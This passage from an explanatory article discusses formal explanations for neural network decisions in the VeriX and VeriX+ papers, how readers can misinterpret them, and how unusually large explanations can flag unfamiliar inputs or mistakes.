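The published examples vary in how easy they are to read. One explanation of a film review in the VeriX+ paper consists of the words "intelligent" and "movies", from a sentence that praises a children's film. As long as these two words stay fixed, small changes to the embeddings of the others cannot flip the predicted sentiment. The paper reports an average of 15 tokens per explanation for film reviews, but this excludes every review whose explanation had 50 tokens or more. Wu and colleagues left those reviews out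 to concentrate on meaningful explanations.

Image explanations are harder to audit because they often contain hundreds of pixels, some of which look irrelevant. In the VeriX paper by Wu and colleagues, for example, the explanation for a handwritten "2" includes dark background pixels that rule out a "0" or a "3". Including them is correct, and an expert may learn something about the network from them, but a reader who expects the explanation to outline the digit may conclude that the tool is broken.

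Even a short explanation can be misread in at least two ways. Someone who sees {3} may infer that features 1 and 2 played no role in the network's calculation, or that changing feature 3 would have changed the answer. Both inferences are false at (1, 1, 1), where changing feature 3 alone leaves m at 0.6 or more. The second mistake is especially likely when the decision is a refusal, because people tend to read a list of reasons as a list of things to fix.

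A useful study could test for these mistakes by giving participants an explanation and several new applicants, then asking which decisions the explanation determines. For some applicants the correct answer would be "cannot tell", because an explanation covers only applicants who match its kept features. Another group could instead receive the closest approved application or the result of a direct query about a protected feature. If professional auditors found planted faults no faster with a proven explanation than with a heuristic one, the proof would still protect them from false claims, but it would not have made their work easier.

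### Explanation size as a warning sign

An auditor can use the size of explanations without reading them. In the VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues tested whether an unusually large explanation indicates that an input is unlike the training data. They took a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits and gave it 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 GTSRB traffic signs. They cropped the photographs and signs to the size of the digits and converted them to greyscale. The network classified every photograph and sign as one of the ten digits.

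The digits had clearly smaller explanations than the other images. Wu and colleagues measured the separation with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50 per cent. Explanation size scored 93 per cent for the photographs and 98 per cent for the traffic signs, in both cases higher than the standard method, which looks for low confidence in the predicted class.

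The size of an explanation can also help identify mistakes. In the comparison of normal and adversarial training described earlier, incorrect predictions had larger explanations on average than correct ones.

A likely reason is that the gap between the network's top two class scores is small for unfamiliar inputs and mistakes. Small changes to a few free pixels can then change the prediction, so the procedure has to keep more pixels in the explanation. If so, explanation size is partly a measure of robustness, but it takes much more computation to obtain than the network's confidence, which is available as soon as the network makes a prediction.

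Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use for formal explanations, not to outperform the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they compared explanation size only with the confidence method. Photographs and traffic signs are also very different from digits. A network that assesses loans is more likely to receive an application from someone with a slightly unusual employment history, and the experiment provides no evidence about cases that subtle.

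A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 applications is unfamiliar, and a size threshold flags 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of ordinary ones. Of every 10,000 applications, it would flag 90 unfamiliar and 990 ordinary ones, so about 8 per cent of the alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm sends the application to an employee for review, but not if it leads to an automatic refusal.
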